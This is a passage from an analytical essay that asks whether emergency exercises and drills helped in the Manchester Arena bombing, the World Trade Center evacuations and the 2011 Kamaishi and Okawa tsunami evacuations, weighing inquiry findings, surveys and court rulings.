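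Some of the self-reports were specific enough to be informative. A surgeon or other clinician involved in theatre decisions said that an exercise had taught the team to leave space in the operating theatres for patients with head injuries. This person had not known to do so before and was certain that the lesson had changed which patients they chose on the night. Another person described a one-way system for moving patients through the emergency department that staff had tried in an exercise and then used. These claims deserve more weight than a general statement that the exercise was vital, because they concern particular decisions that an investigator with theatre records could check. Nobody appears to have done so, however, and the claim that lives were saved rests on the opinion of people who worked extremely hard that night.

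Self-selection is a further difficulty, both in attendance at the exercises and in the survey. One interviewee described consultants who had wanted to take part in the exercises and then came in on the night of the bombing. Such people might have felt well prepared without Socrates. Employers passed the survey link to their staff, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Only 13 of Elsa's 108 participants answered it, though many of the others may not have worked on the response. People with something to say about exercises were probably more likely to answer.

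Fifty-nine people volunteered to be interviewed, and the researchers interviewed 21, of whom 13 had taken part in exercises. Five of the 21 were emergency planning officers, whose job is to write plans and arrange exercises. None were junior doctors, who do much of the work in an emergency department at night.

The researchers attribute the lack of difference in performance to untrained staff gaining from trained colleagues, which is a reasonable explanation. One interviewee said that colleagues had been glad to have someone there who knew what to do. The researchers also found that the response relied too heavily on experienced people who had recently exercised. In addition, nearly half of the "non-exercised" group had practised their major incident plan in the previous three years, so the survey compared people with recent practice to people with somewhat less.

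This may help explain the lack of difference, but the survey would have looked much the same if Socrates had done nothing for individual performance. Comparing hospitals could separate the two possibilities. If knowledge spread from trained to untrained staff, hospitals that sent more people to Socrates should have done better than those that sent few. Skryabina and colleagues did not report results by hospital, and 86 responses would have been too few for that comparison.

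There is therefore good evidence that participants felt better prepared, but only weak evidence that they did better work than colleagues who had not attended. The evidence is strongest for the distribution plan, where the best support comes from outside the study. Saunders, who had no stake in the exercises and heard from many critics of the emergency services, accepted that the draft plan had worked.

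### Exercise Winchester Accord

The police and fire services had staged their own large rehearsal in May 2016, six months after the Paris attacks. In Exercise Winchester Accord, actors playing suicide bombers and gunmen attacked the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre on the edge of the city. The firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. Saunders called the exercise "a disaster" when he heard the evidence, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*.

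Witnesses gave different reasons for the delay. Michael Lawlor, a fire officer who specialised in liaison with other services, said the fire and ambulance services had both been expecting a call from the police, according to Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*. The National reported that his colleague John Fletcher told the inquiry a police inspector at the inner cordon would not let the fire and ambulance crews through. It also quoted his complaint that "quite a few" police officers had paid little attention to the other services' part in the exercise. Both reasons may be correct, since crews could have waited for a call and then been held at the cordon. The length of the delay is also uncertain. A Sky News summary in Counter-IED Report's *Manchester Arena inquiry* puts it at more than two hours for both paramedics and firefighters.

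The police call was supposed to come from a firearms commander or the force duty officer, the control room inspector who leads the police response until senior commanders take over. In a terrorist attack this one inspector had to direct armed officers, keep superiors informed, work through the force's plans and tell the other emergency services what was happening. The force duty officer in Winchester Accord could not keep up, particularly in the early stages. David Whittle, a former inspector who had run firearms training for 20 years, told the inquiry that the role was an "impossible task" and that this had been clear long before the bombing.

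Winchester Accord, held in a shopping centre, was useful in one respect, because the organisers learned from it that the force duty officer had too much to do and that rescuers would be stuck outside until the police spoke to them. Few of the exercises in Boston or Manchester produced a finding so specific and so serious. Lawlor rightly concluded at the time that the police had concentrated on the attackers rather than on what the fire and ambulance services needed, and he contacted the force to try to correct this.

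The police received more warnings in 2016. In July they took part in Exercise Sherman, which simulated a terrorist attack in the City Room, where the real attack took place ten months later. Later that year the national police inspectorate examined how ready the force was for a terrorist attack. An inspector told an assistant chief constable in person that the force relied too heavily on the force duty officer. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) dates that conversation to six months before the bombing.

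### The same faults on the night

The police response began well. Greater Manchester Police sent many armed officers to the arena, and they quickly established that there was no gunman in the City Room. They posted guards at its entrances to keep out any attacker. The police had concentrated on this part of the job in Winchester Accord, so there is some evidence that practice helped here too. But firearms officers also train for armed incidents as their daily work, so the exercise may have added little.

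From then on the response went wrong in ways that Lawlor would have recognised. Inspector Dale Sexton, the force duty officer, declared Operation Plato, the national protocol for a marauding terrorist attack, in which attackers move from victim to victim. He did not tell the fire and ambulance services, and people had difficulty reaching him by phone. The three services' control rooms had no shared radio channel, and their commanders did not gather in one place. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists the lack of a shared channel among the 12 main failures.

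Firefighters did not reach the arena for more than two hours. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* calls the service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". Saunders heard from firefighters who were angry and ashamed that they had not joined the rescue, and found that none of them had been reluctant to take risks. Their commanders lacked information that the police already had. The police commander and armed officers in the City Room thought it was safe enough for unprotected rescuers, but nobody from the other services asked them.

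One paramedic worked in the City Room for the first 44 minutes, and only three entered it in total. In Boston, crews had sent the last critical patient to hospital after 48 minutes. Boston had doctors and ambulances beside the finish line, so the comparison is harsh, but ambulances with stretchers were standing outside the arena. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured down flights of stairs on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. One young woman, Lucy Jarvis, lay on the floor of the station concourse for two hours before an ambulance took her to hospital. She had a 14-hour operation and stayed for eight weeks.

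The inquiry concluded that John Atkinson, one of the 22 people who died, would probably have survived with a better emergency response. It found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have survived, and no possibility that the other 20 could have. These findings concern the whole response, including first aid and the speed of evacuation, so they do not measure how much harm resulted from ignoring one exercise.

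Sexton disputed the finding that he had been overwhelmed. He told the inquiry that he had deliberately not told the other services about Operation Plato. Under the protocol, only armed officers should work in a "hot zone", and he feared that the other services would not send responders into the City Room if they knew. The Independent reported that Saunders nevertheless ruled that Sexton "simply had too much to do".

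If Sexton's account is right, lightening his workload would not have led him to make that call. But his account would still count against the force's preparation, because it would mean the officer in charge believed that following the plan would leave wounded people without help. Winchester Accord had already given the police a reason to examine this problem, because the rules about danger had kept rescuers at a cordon for 90 minutes. The inquiry later recommended that specialist rescuers go forward unless commanders have good evidence for holding them back.

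### Why the police did not correct the faults

Saunders called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for a similar attack. He blamed the follow-up to exercises more than the exercises themselves. Debriefs were less effective than they might have been, so the services did not always identify the changes they needed, and they did not always fix the shortcomings they did identify.

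Part of the trouble was that the services affected by the fault could not correct it. The firefighters had waited outside the cordon, so they knew what had gone wrong. But the force duty officer worked for the police, and only the police could give some of that officer's tasks to someone else. The exercise may have looked better to the police than to the firefighters, since armed officers had dealt with the attackers. A fire officer could write to the police about the problem but could not make them reply or reorganise a control room.

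More exercises were also a poor remedy because the role was overloaded. Practice makes people faster at tasks they are able to do, but it will not let an inspector with one telephone handle ten urgent tasks at once. Rehearsing the role again would only confirm the overload. Someone had to change the job, by adding staff or by arranging for the other services to get their information another way.

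Many of the key responders had not exercised together either. The inquiry recommended that the ambulance service include its non-specialist staff in exercises with other organisations. It made a similar recommendation to North West Fire Control, which dispatches the region's fire crews, especially for exercises that test how quickly the services send people. On the night, many of the non-specialists who responded knew little or nothing about the plans. Greater Manchester Police had a contingency plan for the arena, but the British Transport Police, which polices the railway station next door, did not know about it, according to The Independent.

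British emergency services also had a national scheme for working together, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles, under which commanders were to meet in one place, share information and assess risks jointly. Every responder was supposed to have trained in it. Saunders found that it had failed in Manchester, as it had in earlier emergencies, and during the hearings he suggested abandoning it. Witnesses persuaded him that the principles were sound and that the services needed more practice, "and the right sort of practice", to follow them.

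The scheme's failure is evidence against the relationships mechanism. If exercises had built working relationships between the services, someone should have used one that night, for instance to ring a fire commander and ask where the engines were. Instead, most police officers and paramedics did not notice that the firefighters were missing. The Jersey Evening Post reported that Saunders told a later hearing this was among the most surprising things he had learned. A few liaison officers, including Lawlor, did know their counterparts, but their contacts did not get rescuers inside.

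### What separated the two halves

The ambulance service sent casualties to the right hospitals using a plan it had tried in March, but on the same night it sent only three paramedics into the City Room. Whatever made the difference therefore varied from task to task within one organisation, so the contrast between the hospitals and the services at the scene can't be explained by how well each organisation was run.

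One difference was how many people had to speak to each other in the first half hour. Under the distribution plan, controllers already knew how many patients each hospital would take, so they did not have to discuss it. The arrangements at the scene depended on conversations, most of which went through a single inspector. When he was busy or chose to stay silent, nobody else was responsible for telling the other services. An exercise can show that a plan depends on one telephone call, but the plan improves only if someone then provides a second route or makes the call unnecessary.

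The hospitals also had an easier task in some respects. Their staff were in their own buildings, doing a more intense version of their daily work, whereas several services had to work together at the scene, in a foyer where another bomb might have gone off and an attacker might still have been at large. The slow rescue may also have contributed to the hospitals' success by giving them time to call in staff and clear beds. Saunders noted that the British system emphasises having hospitals ready before patients arrive, and he was concerned about how long the injured had waited because of the arrangements that night.

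Recency is a weaker explanation. Socrates took place 54 days before the attack and Winchester Accord a year before it, and hospital staff said the short gap had helped. But the police's problem was an overloaded role they had left in place, not a forgotten skill, and it would have been just as serious a week after the exercise.

What we know about the hospitals comes largely from staff who volunteered to describe their own work, while what we know about the scene comes from a public inquiry in which lawyers questioned reluctant witnesses over years of hearings. The inquiry also showed how unreliable an organisation's own account can be. During an earlier review, the chief constable of Greater Manchester Police said the force could prove that Sexton had told the other services about Operation Plato. Sexton had not, and the chief constable was repeating in good faith what colleagues had told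 him. A questionnaire sent to the force that summer might well have found that officers thought their exercises had helped, and a hostile examination of the hospitals might have found more mistakes than the staff reported. This difference in scrutiny probably exaggerates the contrast between the hospitals and the police, but it doesn't account for all of it, because the inquiry itself distinguished between the distribution of patients and the rescue.

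The clearest remaining difference is what people did with the results of their exercises. Hospital staff had less than eight weeks after Socrates, and they used that time to sort out the blood supply and revise their plans. The police had a year after Winchester Accord. Not all the corrections were difficult or expensive. The first entries in Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's published timeline of changes after the bombing include a shared radio channel for the three services, which their control rooms test three times a day, and a new instruction that automatically sends a fire commander to the scene. Both are dated May 2017, so the services introduced them within nine days of the attack.

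## Fire drills and the evacuation of the World Trade Center in 2001

The Manchester Arena rescue depended on several organisations communicating with each other. Evacuating an office building is much simpler, so practice should be most likely to help there. The best evidence comes from the twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York. Occupants evacuated the towers after a bombing in 1993, the owner then changed the buildings and the training, and thousands of people had to evacuate again on 11 September 2001. Researchers later asked survivors about their drills and how quickly they got out.

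### The evacuation of 1993

On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off at least 450 kg of explosives in the garage under the towers, killing six people. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), the federal investigation of the 2001 evacuation, also describes the 1993 evacuation. The explosion disabled the emergency communication system, so occupants got no central instructions. Smoke rose through the lift and stair shafts, and the stair lights failed after about an hour and a quarter. People on the upper floors took one and a half to three hours to get out. The offices were empty after about four hours, and rescuers needed another four to free the last people from the lifts.

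Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2011) report in *The World Trade Center evacuation study* that some people in the North Tower waited up to four hours before starting to leave, and that firefighters found workers still at their desks six hours after the order to leave. The six-hour figure doesn't fit the federal timeline. For *Human Behavior in the World Trade Center Evacuation*, Fahy and Proulx (1997) surveyed about 1,600 members of the towers' fire safety teams and received just over 400 replies. Employees with a safety role may have behaved differently from their colleagues, so this survey is a poor baseline for ordinary office workers' behavior.

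### New stair lights and a short drill

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency that owned the towers, spent about $250 million on repairs and safety improvements. It put luminous paint on the stairs and handrails, gave the stair lights several sources of power, and installed a new alarm system. Each floor had a warden, deputies and searchers, and the wardens now got flashlights, whistles and special training.

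Every tenant had to hold a fire drill every six months. Staff had three days' notice and heard another announcement just before the drill began. When the alarm sounded, the warden gathered everyone in the central hallway beside a stairwell. The safety team pointed out the nearest stairs and told people to obey instructions and not to use the lifts. They also told people that in a fire they should go down three floors and wait.

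Few people entered the stairwells during fire drills at the World Trade Center before the 2001 attacks. A 1973 New York law prevented employers from requiring staff to enter the stairs in a drill, so employers could not make them practice the main part of an evacuation. The restriction lasted until 2005, and Gershon and colleagues attribute it to fears of injuries and lawsuits.

### Why the 2001 evacuation was faster

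Hijacked aircraft hit the North Tower at 8:46 am and the South Tower at 9:03. The South Tower collapsed at 9:59 and the North Tower at 10:28. Averill and colleagues estimate that about 17,400 people were inside when the first plane hit and that about 87% of them escaped. Everyone who escaped from the North Tower got out within 102 minutes, much less than the roughly four hours it took to clear the offices in 1993.

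The drills are only one possible reason. The towers were less than half full, with about 8,900 people in the North Tower and 8,500 in the South. In computer simulations with 19,800 people in each tower, about 14,000 did not get out in time. The stairs also had working lights and less smoke than in 1993, and nearly all the survivors who compared the two evacuations remembered the earlier one as slower and more stressful. A third of North Tower survivors said the luminous markings had helped them. As with Boston's medical tents, the best-documented improvement followed a real emergency rather than an exercise.

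About one survivor in six had also been in the towers during the 1993 bombing, but that experience affected people differently. One survivor from a floor in the 70s of the North Tower decided there was no point in staying this time. Another, also from a floor in the 70s, waited longer because of 1993, hoping for directions over the loudspeakers. Several no longer trusted the Port Authority's announcements.

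### The Columbia survey

Gershon and her colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, wanted to know which of these people had left sooner and why. They designed a 95-item questionnaire with help from survivors, and people filled it in about two years after the attack. They began with a random sample from the list of security badges, but also recruited from the city's health registry of people exposed to the disaster and through their own website. This produced a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer, who may not represent everyone in the towers. Of the 1,767 who replied, 1,444 had evacuated the towers that day.

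The sample looks sound on the timing of the evacuation. Its average times were 40 minutes in the North Tower and 22 in the South, close to the 42 and 25 minutes that federal investigators (Averill and colleagues) found by telephoning 803 randomly chosen survivors. However, both surveys relied on memory, and neither could include anyone who had died.

Eighty per cent of the Columbia sample had taken part in a fire drill in their building, but only 10% had entered a stairwell during one and 6% had left the building. Their knowledge was correspondingly poor. Only 42% knew that there were three sets of stairs, and 20% knew what to do when the alarm sounded. About a quarter thought they could escape from the roof, and another quarter weren't sure.

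The researchers combined ten items, including drills, familiarity with the building and whether the person had evacuated it before, into a scale of knowledge and experience. The average score was 3.3 out of ten. People with higher scores did not start evacuating sooner or get out faster.

A second scale, "safety climate", measured what the employer had arranged. Its eight items included whether someone was responsible for getting everyone out, whether staff had written instructions, and whether managers joined the drills. People with high scores started evacuating sooner than people with extremely low ones. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high, and 1 means no difference.

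| Group | More likely to | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safety climate, North Tower | Start sooner | 3.25 (1.08 to 9.75) |
| Strong safety climate, South Tower | Start sooner | 2.36 (1.06 to 5.28) |
| Strong safety climate, South Tower | Get out faster | 2.28 (1.05 to 4.96) |
| Thought at once that the situation was serious | Start sooner | 3.78 (2.93 to 4.88) |
| Fire safety team members | Start later | 1.67 (1.22 to 2.28) |
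| Fire safety team members | Take longer to get out | 1.67 (1.05 to 2.67) |

The survey can't support the conclusion that good employers help and drills don't. Drills were only one of the ten items in the knowledge scale, and four people in five had taken part in one, so the survey could easily have missed a benefit from drills alone. The climate scale also included whether managers and colleagues took part in drills.

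The climate results are fragile too. The lower ends of their intervals are barely above 1, and the researchers tested so many factors that some would have passed the usual significance threshold by chance. The climate score made no difference to the total time in the North Tower. People who got away quickly may also have remembered their employer more kindly. A strong safety climate probably helped people leave promptly, but the survey can't establish by how much.

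### Why fire safety team members left later

The people with the most training left later than everyone else, partly because their duties kept them on the floor. The Port Authority's procedures required wardens to report the emergency, choose a safe staircase and make sure that colleagues left, while searchers went round collecting people. A late start by wardens and searchers could therefore mean that their training had worked.

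But training may not be the whole explanation. People with a background in the military, the police or the emergency services also started evacuating later, by a similar margin (odds ratio 1.76), and most of them presumably had no assigned duty that morning. People inclined to take charge may be more likely to join a fire safety team.

Gershon and colleagues write that the team members "undoubtedly" helped many others leave. Averill and colleagues found examples in both towers. On the 40th floor of the North Tower, a warden grabbed the arm of an employee who was still typing an email and pulled them out of their seat. In the South Tower, a warden told colleagues to ignore an announcement that they should stay where they were. As in Manchester, some people without training may have benefited from the training of others.

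The help floor wardens gave is harder to measure. Among survivors who received help from others, only 9% mentioned a floor warden, while 44% mentioned police or firefighters. People who followed a group or an informal leader started evacuating later than those who didn't, though perhaps they needed a leader because they had hesitated. The surveys also leave out any team member who stayed too long and died, so the delay among wardens was probably longer than survivors reported.

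### What the federal investigators found about delay

In the North Tower, the median delay before people started to leave was three minutes up to the 76th floor and five minutes on the floors just below the impact. Averill and colleagues' statistical model of the delay accounted for about half of the variation between people. People delayed mainly because they were looking for information, calling relatives or gathering belongings, and much of this activity was prompted by signs of danger such as smoke and damage. The model didn't include training, so it isn't evidence for or against a benefit from drills.

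On the stairs, conditions mattered more than preparation. In *Evacuating Damaged and Destroyed Buildings on 9/11*, Groeger, Stellman and colleagues studied 5,023 people who left the towers or other damaged buildings nearby. Among those who used only the stairs, each additional physical obstacle, such as smoke or a locked door, raised the odds of taking more than an hour to get out by about 60%.

Most people therefore had only a little to gain from starting sooner. Someone in the North Tower who took 40 minutes to get out could have saved about six minutes by leaving at once. Nobody above the 91st floor could escape, and about 107 people from lower floors died, many of them trapped by debris or doing emergency work. For people high in the South Tower, however, a few minutes could determine whether they survived, because they had only the 16 minutes between the two impacts to get below the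 78th floor. About 620 people from the 78th floor and above died, so no survey could include them, although their drill records would be the most informative.

### What people had practised

In the telephone survey, people's knowledge closely matched the content of the drills. Two-thirds of the survivors had taken part in a drill in the previous 12 months, and 93% of those said someone had shown them the nearest stairs. But 82% had not gone into the stairs during the drill, and about half of all the survivors had never used a stairwell in the towers.

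On 11 September, about a quarter of the Columbia sample had difficulty following the stairs, because in places people had to leave the staircase and walk along a corridor to rejoin it. One survivor told federal investigators that everyone stopped at the corridor doors, afraid that they were making a mistake or that the door would lock behind them. A single walk to the ground floor would have shown them the route. More than a third had trouble finding an exit to the street, which few drills had reached.

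Some people waited in the hallway, as they had practised. About one in nine of those interviewed face to face from the North Tower, and one in six from the South, delayed leaving to wait for instructions. An occupant in the 30s of the North Tower said, "We went out to the hallway to listen for any instructions." None came, because the impact had damaged the public address system.

In the South Tower, some people got out sooner by breaking the rule against using lifts. Around one in six survivors used them, and Averill and colleagues estimate that lift use and leaving before the second impact together saved about 3,000 lives. The rule was sensible for a fire on one floor, but not for the minutes before the second plane hit.

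People learned what the drills had made them do and little more. This narrow lesson is based on the match between what they had practised and what they knew. Gershon and colleagues did not report whether the few who had entered the stairs in a drill got out faster than the rest. Their recommendation that drills should take people into the stairs is still reasonable. A drill that ends in a safe place, like the run to high ground that some Japanese schoolchildren practised before the 2011 tsunami, at least rehearses the whole route.

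### Did drills save Morgan Stanley's staff?

Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, is the usual example of a firm that did practise the route. It was the largest tenant, with about 2,700 staff in the South Tower, all below the floors that the plane hit. Its head of security, Rick Rescorla, is said to have held frequent drills after 1993 in which employees walked down the stairs in pairs. If so, the drills went further than the city's rules let an employer require. On 11 September he told staff to leave despite the announcement that the building was secure. Nearly all of them survived, but Rescorla died after going back up to look for others.

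However, almost everyone on the lower floors survived. Roughly 5,600 people were below the impact floors of the South Tower, and Averill and colleagues found that only 11 of them died. If all of Morgan Stanley's staff were at work that morning, about 2,900 of the 5,600 were with other firms. Even if all 11 deaths were in that group, more than 99% of it survived, whether or not they had taken part in Rescorla's drills.

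Leaving early still mattered. Averill and colleagues estimated that if nobody had left the South Tower before the second impact and no lifts had worked, more than 3,000 people would have been inside when it collapsed, including over 2,000 trapped above the 78th floor. Of the remaining 1,000 or so on the lower floors, several hundred could have been Morgan Stanley staff, which is a rough upper limit on how many of its employees could have been saved by leaving early.

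But people at other firms left early too. Between 86% and 91% of the South Tower's survivors began evacuating before the second plane hit. Even if every Morgan Stanley employee was among them, well over half of the other firms' staff on the lower floors must have been too. The drills could have made a difference only for employees who would otherwise have stayed at their desks or turned back.

Rescorla's order to leave may have mattered as much as his drills. In the federal interviews, most people who were told to leave did so, and 21% of South Tower survivors said they left mainly because they were told to. A manager who contradicted the loudspeaker announcements could have emptied a floor that had never held a drill. To separate the effect of the order from that of the drills, a researcher would need to know when Morgan Stanley's staff and people at other firms on neighbouring floors left,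 and whether anyone had told them to go.

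## Tsunami evacuation at Kamaishi and Okawa, 2011

Unlike most office workers in the World Trade Center, some schoolchildren in Kamaishi, a city of about 40,000 people on the north-east coast of Japan, had practised their whole evacuation route. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 2:46 pm on 11 March 2011, nearly 600 of them ran to high ground ahead of the tsunami, and newspapers called their survival the "Miracle of Kamaishi". The same tsunami killed most of the pupils at Okawa Elementary School, further south, and well over 100 people in a public building in Kamaishi where residents had held tsunami drills. Iwate Prefecture (2025) puts Kamaishi's toll at 1,064 dead and 152 missing.

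### What Kamaishi taught its pupils

Toshitaka Katada, a disaster prevention specialist at Gunma University, started working in Kamaishi in 2004. He began with seminars for adults, but he recalled in the Japanese magazine Wedge that few came and that those who did were already worried about disasters. He turned to the schools because children pass on what they learn to their parents and later have families of their own. The teachers were unenthusiastic. When an earthquake struck in 2006, fewer than 10% of the city's schoolchildren evacuated, according to the Embassy of Japan in Israel's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*.

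About three years before the tsunami, Kamaishi's board of education added tsunamis to ordinary lessons. Sixth-graders studied local tsunamis in social studies and the physics of the waves in science, and wrote an essay about the 1896 tsunami, The Japan Times reported. Kamaishi East Junior High School had its own programme, which also taught first aid and had pupils draw a hazard map. The pupils held earthquake drills "several times", which is not many if that covers all three years, and some of the drills were joint ones with the neighbouring Unosumai Elementary School. *Lessons from Disasters* (2013), an article in the government magazine Highlighting Japan, reports that older pupils also practised moving elderly people in two-wheeled carts.

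Katada gave the children three rules. The first was not to fixate on assumptions, including the hazard map, which shows the areas officials expect a tsunami to flood, because the next tsunami could be larger than the one the map assumed. The second was to do whatever they could in the situation they were in, so they should leave a refuge if they could reach a safer one. The third was to take the lead in evacuating, because people tend to wait until someone else goes.

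In *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*, Katada and Kanai (2016) contrast this approach with lessons that frighten children or only give them facts. They wanted children to decide for themselves to leave, so pupils learned a route and also that they might have to abandon it. Families practised the local principle of *tendenko*, by which each person flees at once and trusts relatives to do the same. Alalouf-Hall, in *The Kamaishi miracle*, describes cards that households put on their doors to show that everyone had left and where they had gone.

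### From the schools to the last refuge

At Kamaishi East, lessons had finished and clubs were about to start. In drills, teachers counted the pupils on the school grounds and then led them to a refuge on higher ground. But the earthquake had cut the power, and the teachers could not use the loudspeakers. The pupils therefore gathered outside and started running without instructions. Not all of them expected a tsunami. One boy told The Japan Times that he saw older students running and followed them. Shin Saito, an English teacher, checked that the classrooms were empty and ran after them.

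The staff at Unosumai Elementary had a different procedure and had already taken the children up to the third floor. When they saw the older pupils running away, they took the children outside and followed them. The tsunami later left a car on the third floor.

Both schools headed for Gozaisho-no-sato, which a guide from Japan's Reconstruction Agency describes as the refuge they normally used in drills. They arrived at about 3:05 pm, according to Alalouf-Hall's timeline. An elderly woman told Saito that part of the cliff behind the refuge had collapsed, which she had never seen in all her years there. The teachers urged everyone on to a second site, a nursing home a few hundred metres up the road. From there they could see the wave sweeping through the town, so they ran further uphill. The water destroyed the first refuge at about 3:20 and stopped short of the second, by a few metres according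 to The Japan Times and by about 100 metres according to the charity SEEDS Asia.

The elementary pupils survived because their teachers left the third floor, and pupils at both schools survived because they left the refuge they had used in drills. Saito thought they would have died if they had moved ten minutes later. The drills had taught them a direction and a route, and made it normal for the younger children to follow the older ones. But the last stages of the escape were not part of the usual drill.

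It is less clear how far Katada's rules explain those last stages. Popular accounts credit the children with judging the first refuge unsafe, but Saito, who was there, said that the woman had warned him and the teachers had then told the children to keep running. The rule about the map may have mattered more at the start. Both schools stood just outside the mapped flood zone, according to *The "Miracle of Kamaishi"*, a Californian safety leaflet by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group. Anyone who trusted the map had a reason to stay in the building.

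About 2,900 of the city's pupils survived and five died, all of whom had been absent from school or had already gone home. Wedge (2011) reports Katada's account of one of the five, a junior high school girl who went to help an old woman living behind her house, as he had taught her to do. An aftershock brought a chest of drawers down on her while she waited for the woman to get ready. Katada calculated a survival rate of 99.8%, but only three of the city's 14 schools were in the tsunami's path, so the rate includes many children whose schools the water never reached.

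### Fifty-one minutes at Okawa

Okawa Elementary School, in Ishinomaki, stood 3.7 km from the bay and about 200 metres from a wide river, on ground less than two metres above sea level. The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit that the parents of 23 pupils won in the Sendai High Court (2018).

The Okawa school had 103 pupils and 11 staff present when the earthquake struck, and the principal was on leave. The children hid under their desks, and then the staff took them out to the schoolyard, where they stayed for more than 40 minutes. Parents and others collected 27 of them, all of whom survived, according to the court's figures. After 3:30 the staff led the remaining 76 towards a raised road junction by the bridge, 6.7 metres above sea level. The tsunami arrived at about 3:37, when the end of the line had barely passed the building next door. Four of these pupils and one teacher survived.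 Ten staff and 74 pupils died, including two pupils who had been absent or had left early. The Japan Times also counts the school bus driver among the dead.

A hill with concrete terraces on its lower slope stood directly behind the schoolyard. About 700 metres away, a track led up to the Bat Forest, a gentle slope more than 20 metres above sea level where the pupils had planted trees in 2007. The deputy head suggested climbing the hill, but the head of the local residents' association said that the tsunami would not come that far. He died too, as did 175 of the 209 residents in the district.

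The Okawa Elementary School Verification Committee's *Accident Verification Report* (2014) names the late decision to leave and the choice of a destination beside the river embankment as the two direct causes. The committee found that staff had probably heard a loudspeaker warning of a major tsunami that told people to stay away from the coast and the river banks. The warning gave no height or arrival time, but some parents and residents had probably told staff about the forecast of six metres.

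The school had a plan, which staff rewrote for the 2007 school year. The committee found that it included the word "tsunami" but that nobody had really expected one. If the schoolyard became unsafe, pupils were to go to "nearby vacant land or a park". In February 2010 the city's education board asked every school to prepare for a large earthquake that government experts considered 99% likely within 30 years. Okawa sent back a manual with "(tsunami)" in its title.

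The High Court held that the principal, his deputy, the senior teacher and the education board should have revised the manual so that pupils could escape a tsunami from such an earthquake. The principal also had to ensure that staff knew and rehearsed the manual, and the board had to check the manual and have any faults corrected. The judges concluded that the pupils would have survived if these officials had done their duty. The court treated the Bat Forest as the refuge the school should have chosen. Suzuki (2018) discusses this point in *Evacuation from Natural Disasters and the Responsibility of Schools*.

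The city argued that its hazard map put the school outside the flood zone and listed it as a tsunami refuge. The judges replied that the map was a rough estimate that ignored possible earthquake damage to the river embankment, which a 1978 earthquake had lowered by about 80 cm. They said that teachers had to judge such maps for themselves because pupils must obey teachers' instructions. This comes close to making Katada's first rule a legal duty. The lower court had blamed the teachers' decisions on the day, whereas the High Court blamed the preparation. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in October 2019. Jiji Press's *Victory for Okawa Families Becomes Final* (2019) describes it as the first final ruling over this tsunami to find fault with earlier preparations.

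Okawa also shows how quickly a school can lose the familiarity it has built up. Eight of its 13 staff had worked there for less than two years, and teachers in the prefecture typically moved after about three. A public leaflet from the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group states that the school had no tsunami plan and held no evacuation drills. The claim about the plan is too strong, and the leaflet is weak evidence that there were no drills. In any case, drills based on the 2007 instructions would have taken the pupils to a park or an empty plot, and might have made the staff less willing to try the hill.

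### The Unosumai disaster prevention centre

Residents of Kamaishi had practised evacuating to the wrong place, the Unosumai District Disaster Prevention Centre. It was a two-storey building about 1.2 km from the shore, further inland than the two schools, and the tsunami almost filled its upper floor. After bereaved families demanded an inquiry, the city appointed a seven-member committee that included academics, lawyers, a journalist, the chair of the families' association and the city's own crisis manager. The city published the committee's report (Kamaishi City, 2014).

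Rescuers found 34 people alive in the building and recovered 69 bodies there. The city first estimated that about 100 people had taken refuge in it. Officials and families later listed local residents who had died or disappeared and removed anyone known to have been elsewhere, which left 241 people, including the survivors. That implies 207 deaths, which is probably too high because the list includes people who only might have been there. The city also counted only those with specific evidence of being in the building and got 163 people and 129 deaths, so most of the people who went there died on either count.

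The building's name was misleading, partly for financial reasons. The city wanted to replace some old offices and add a fire station, and it could borrow more easily for a disaster facility. It listed the centre as a shelter for longer stays after a disaster, and listed four other places for fleeing a tsunami, including a shrine and the hill behind a temple. Officials published these lists but never told residents plainly that the centre was not a tsunami refuge.

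The drills added to the confusion. The neighbourhood's volunteer disaster group wanted more people to take part, but many residents were elderly or disabled, and residents had complained of the cold at the outdoor refuges. The group's officers asked the head of the city's disaster section if they could use the centre instead, and he agreed. Sixty-eight people went there in a tsunami drill in May 2010, 130 in a general disaster drill that August, and 101 in another tsunami drill on 3 March 2011, eight days before the real tsunami. In that last drill, more people went to the centre than to the shrine or the temple.

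City staff collected these numbers but did not act on them. The manager of the city office in the building had also warned colleagues by email in March 2010, after 34 people sheltered in the centre during an alert for a tsunami from Chile. He pointed out that everyone would have to leave the building in a really big tsunami, and asked whether it was right to have let people in. As with the overloaded police inspector in Manchester, people had noticed the fault but not corrected it.

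On 11 March two block leaders went round calling their neighbours to the centre, as they had practised. Most people seem to have walked there without hurrying. Some sat on benches outside until they heard someone shout that the tsunami was coming. City staff in the building let people in; their emergency instructions included accepting evacuees. Several survivors said they had thought the centre was the official refuge because the drills used it. Another knew the shrine was the right place, but went to the centre because the drills used it and being with everyone else felt safer.

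The committee concluded that the disaster was avoidable and that the city bore a heavy responsibility. A neighbourhood officer explained that the sessions had been "drills for the sake of drills" and that in a real tsunami people were supposed to go to the temple. But residents had rehearsed a complete evacuation to a place that flooded, unlike the office workers in New York, whose drills left out the stairs they would need. People also followed neighbours they knew and trusted, which made things worse.

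This is strong evidence that drills can change what people do, but the drills were not the only cause. Thirty-four people went to the centre in February 2010, before anyone had held a drill there, and only four went during an earthquake on 9 March 2011, six days after the drill that drew 101. On the day of the disaster, the official forecast was at first only three metres, less than half the height of the sea wall, and some residents said they would have acted differently if they had heard ten. The committee named both the drills and the forecast among the causes, but it could not judge statistically how people had interpreted the three-metre warning, because there were few survivors and many did not want to be interviewed.

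### How much the drills explain

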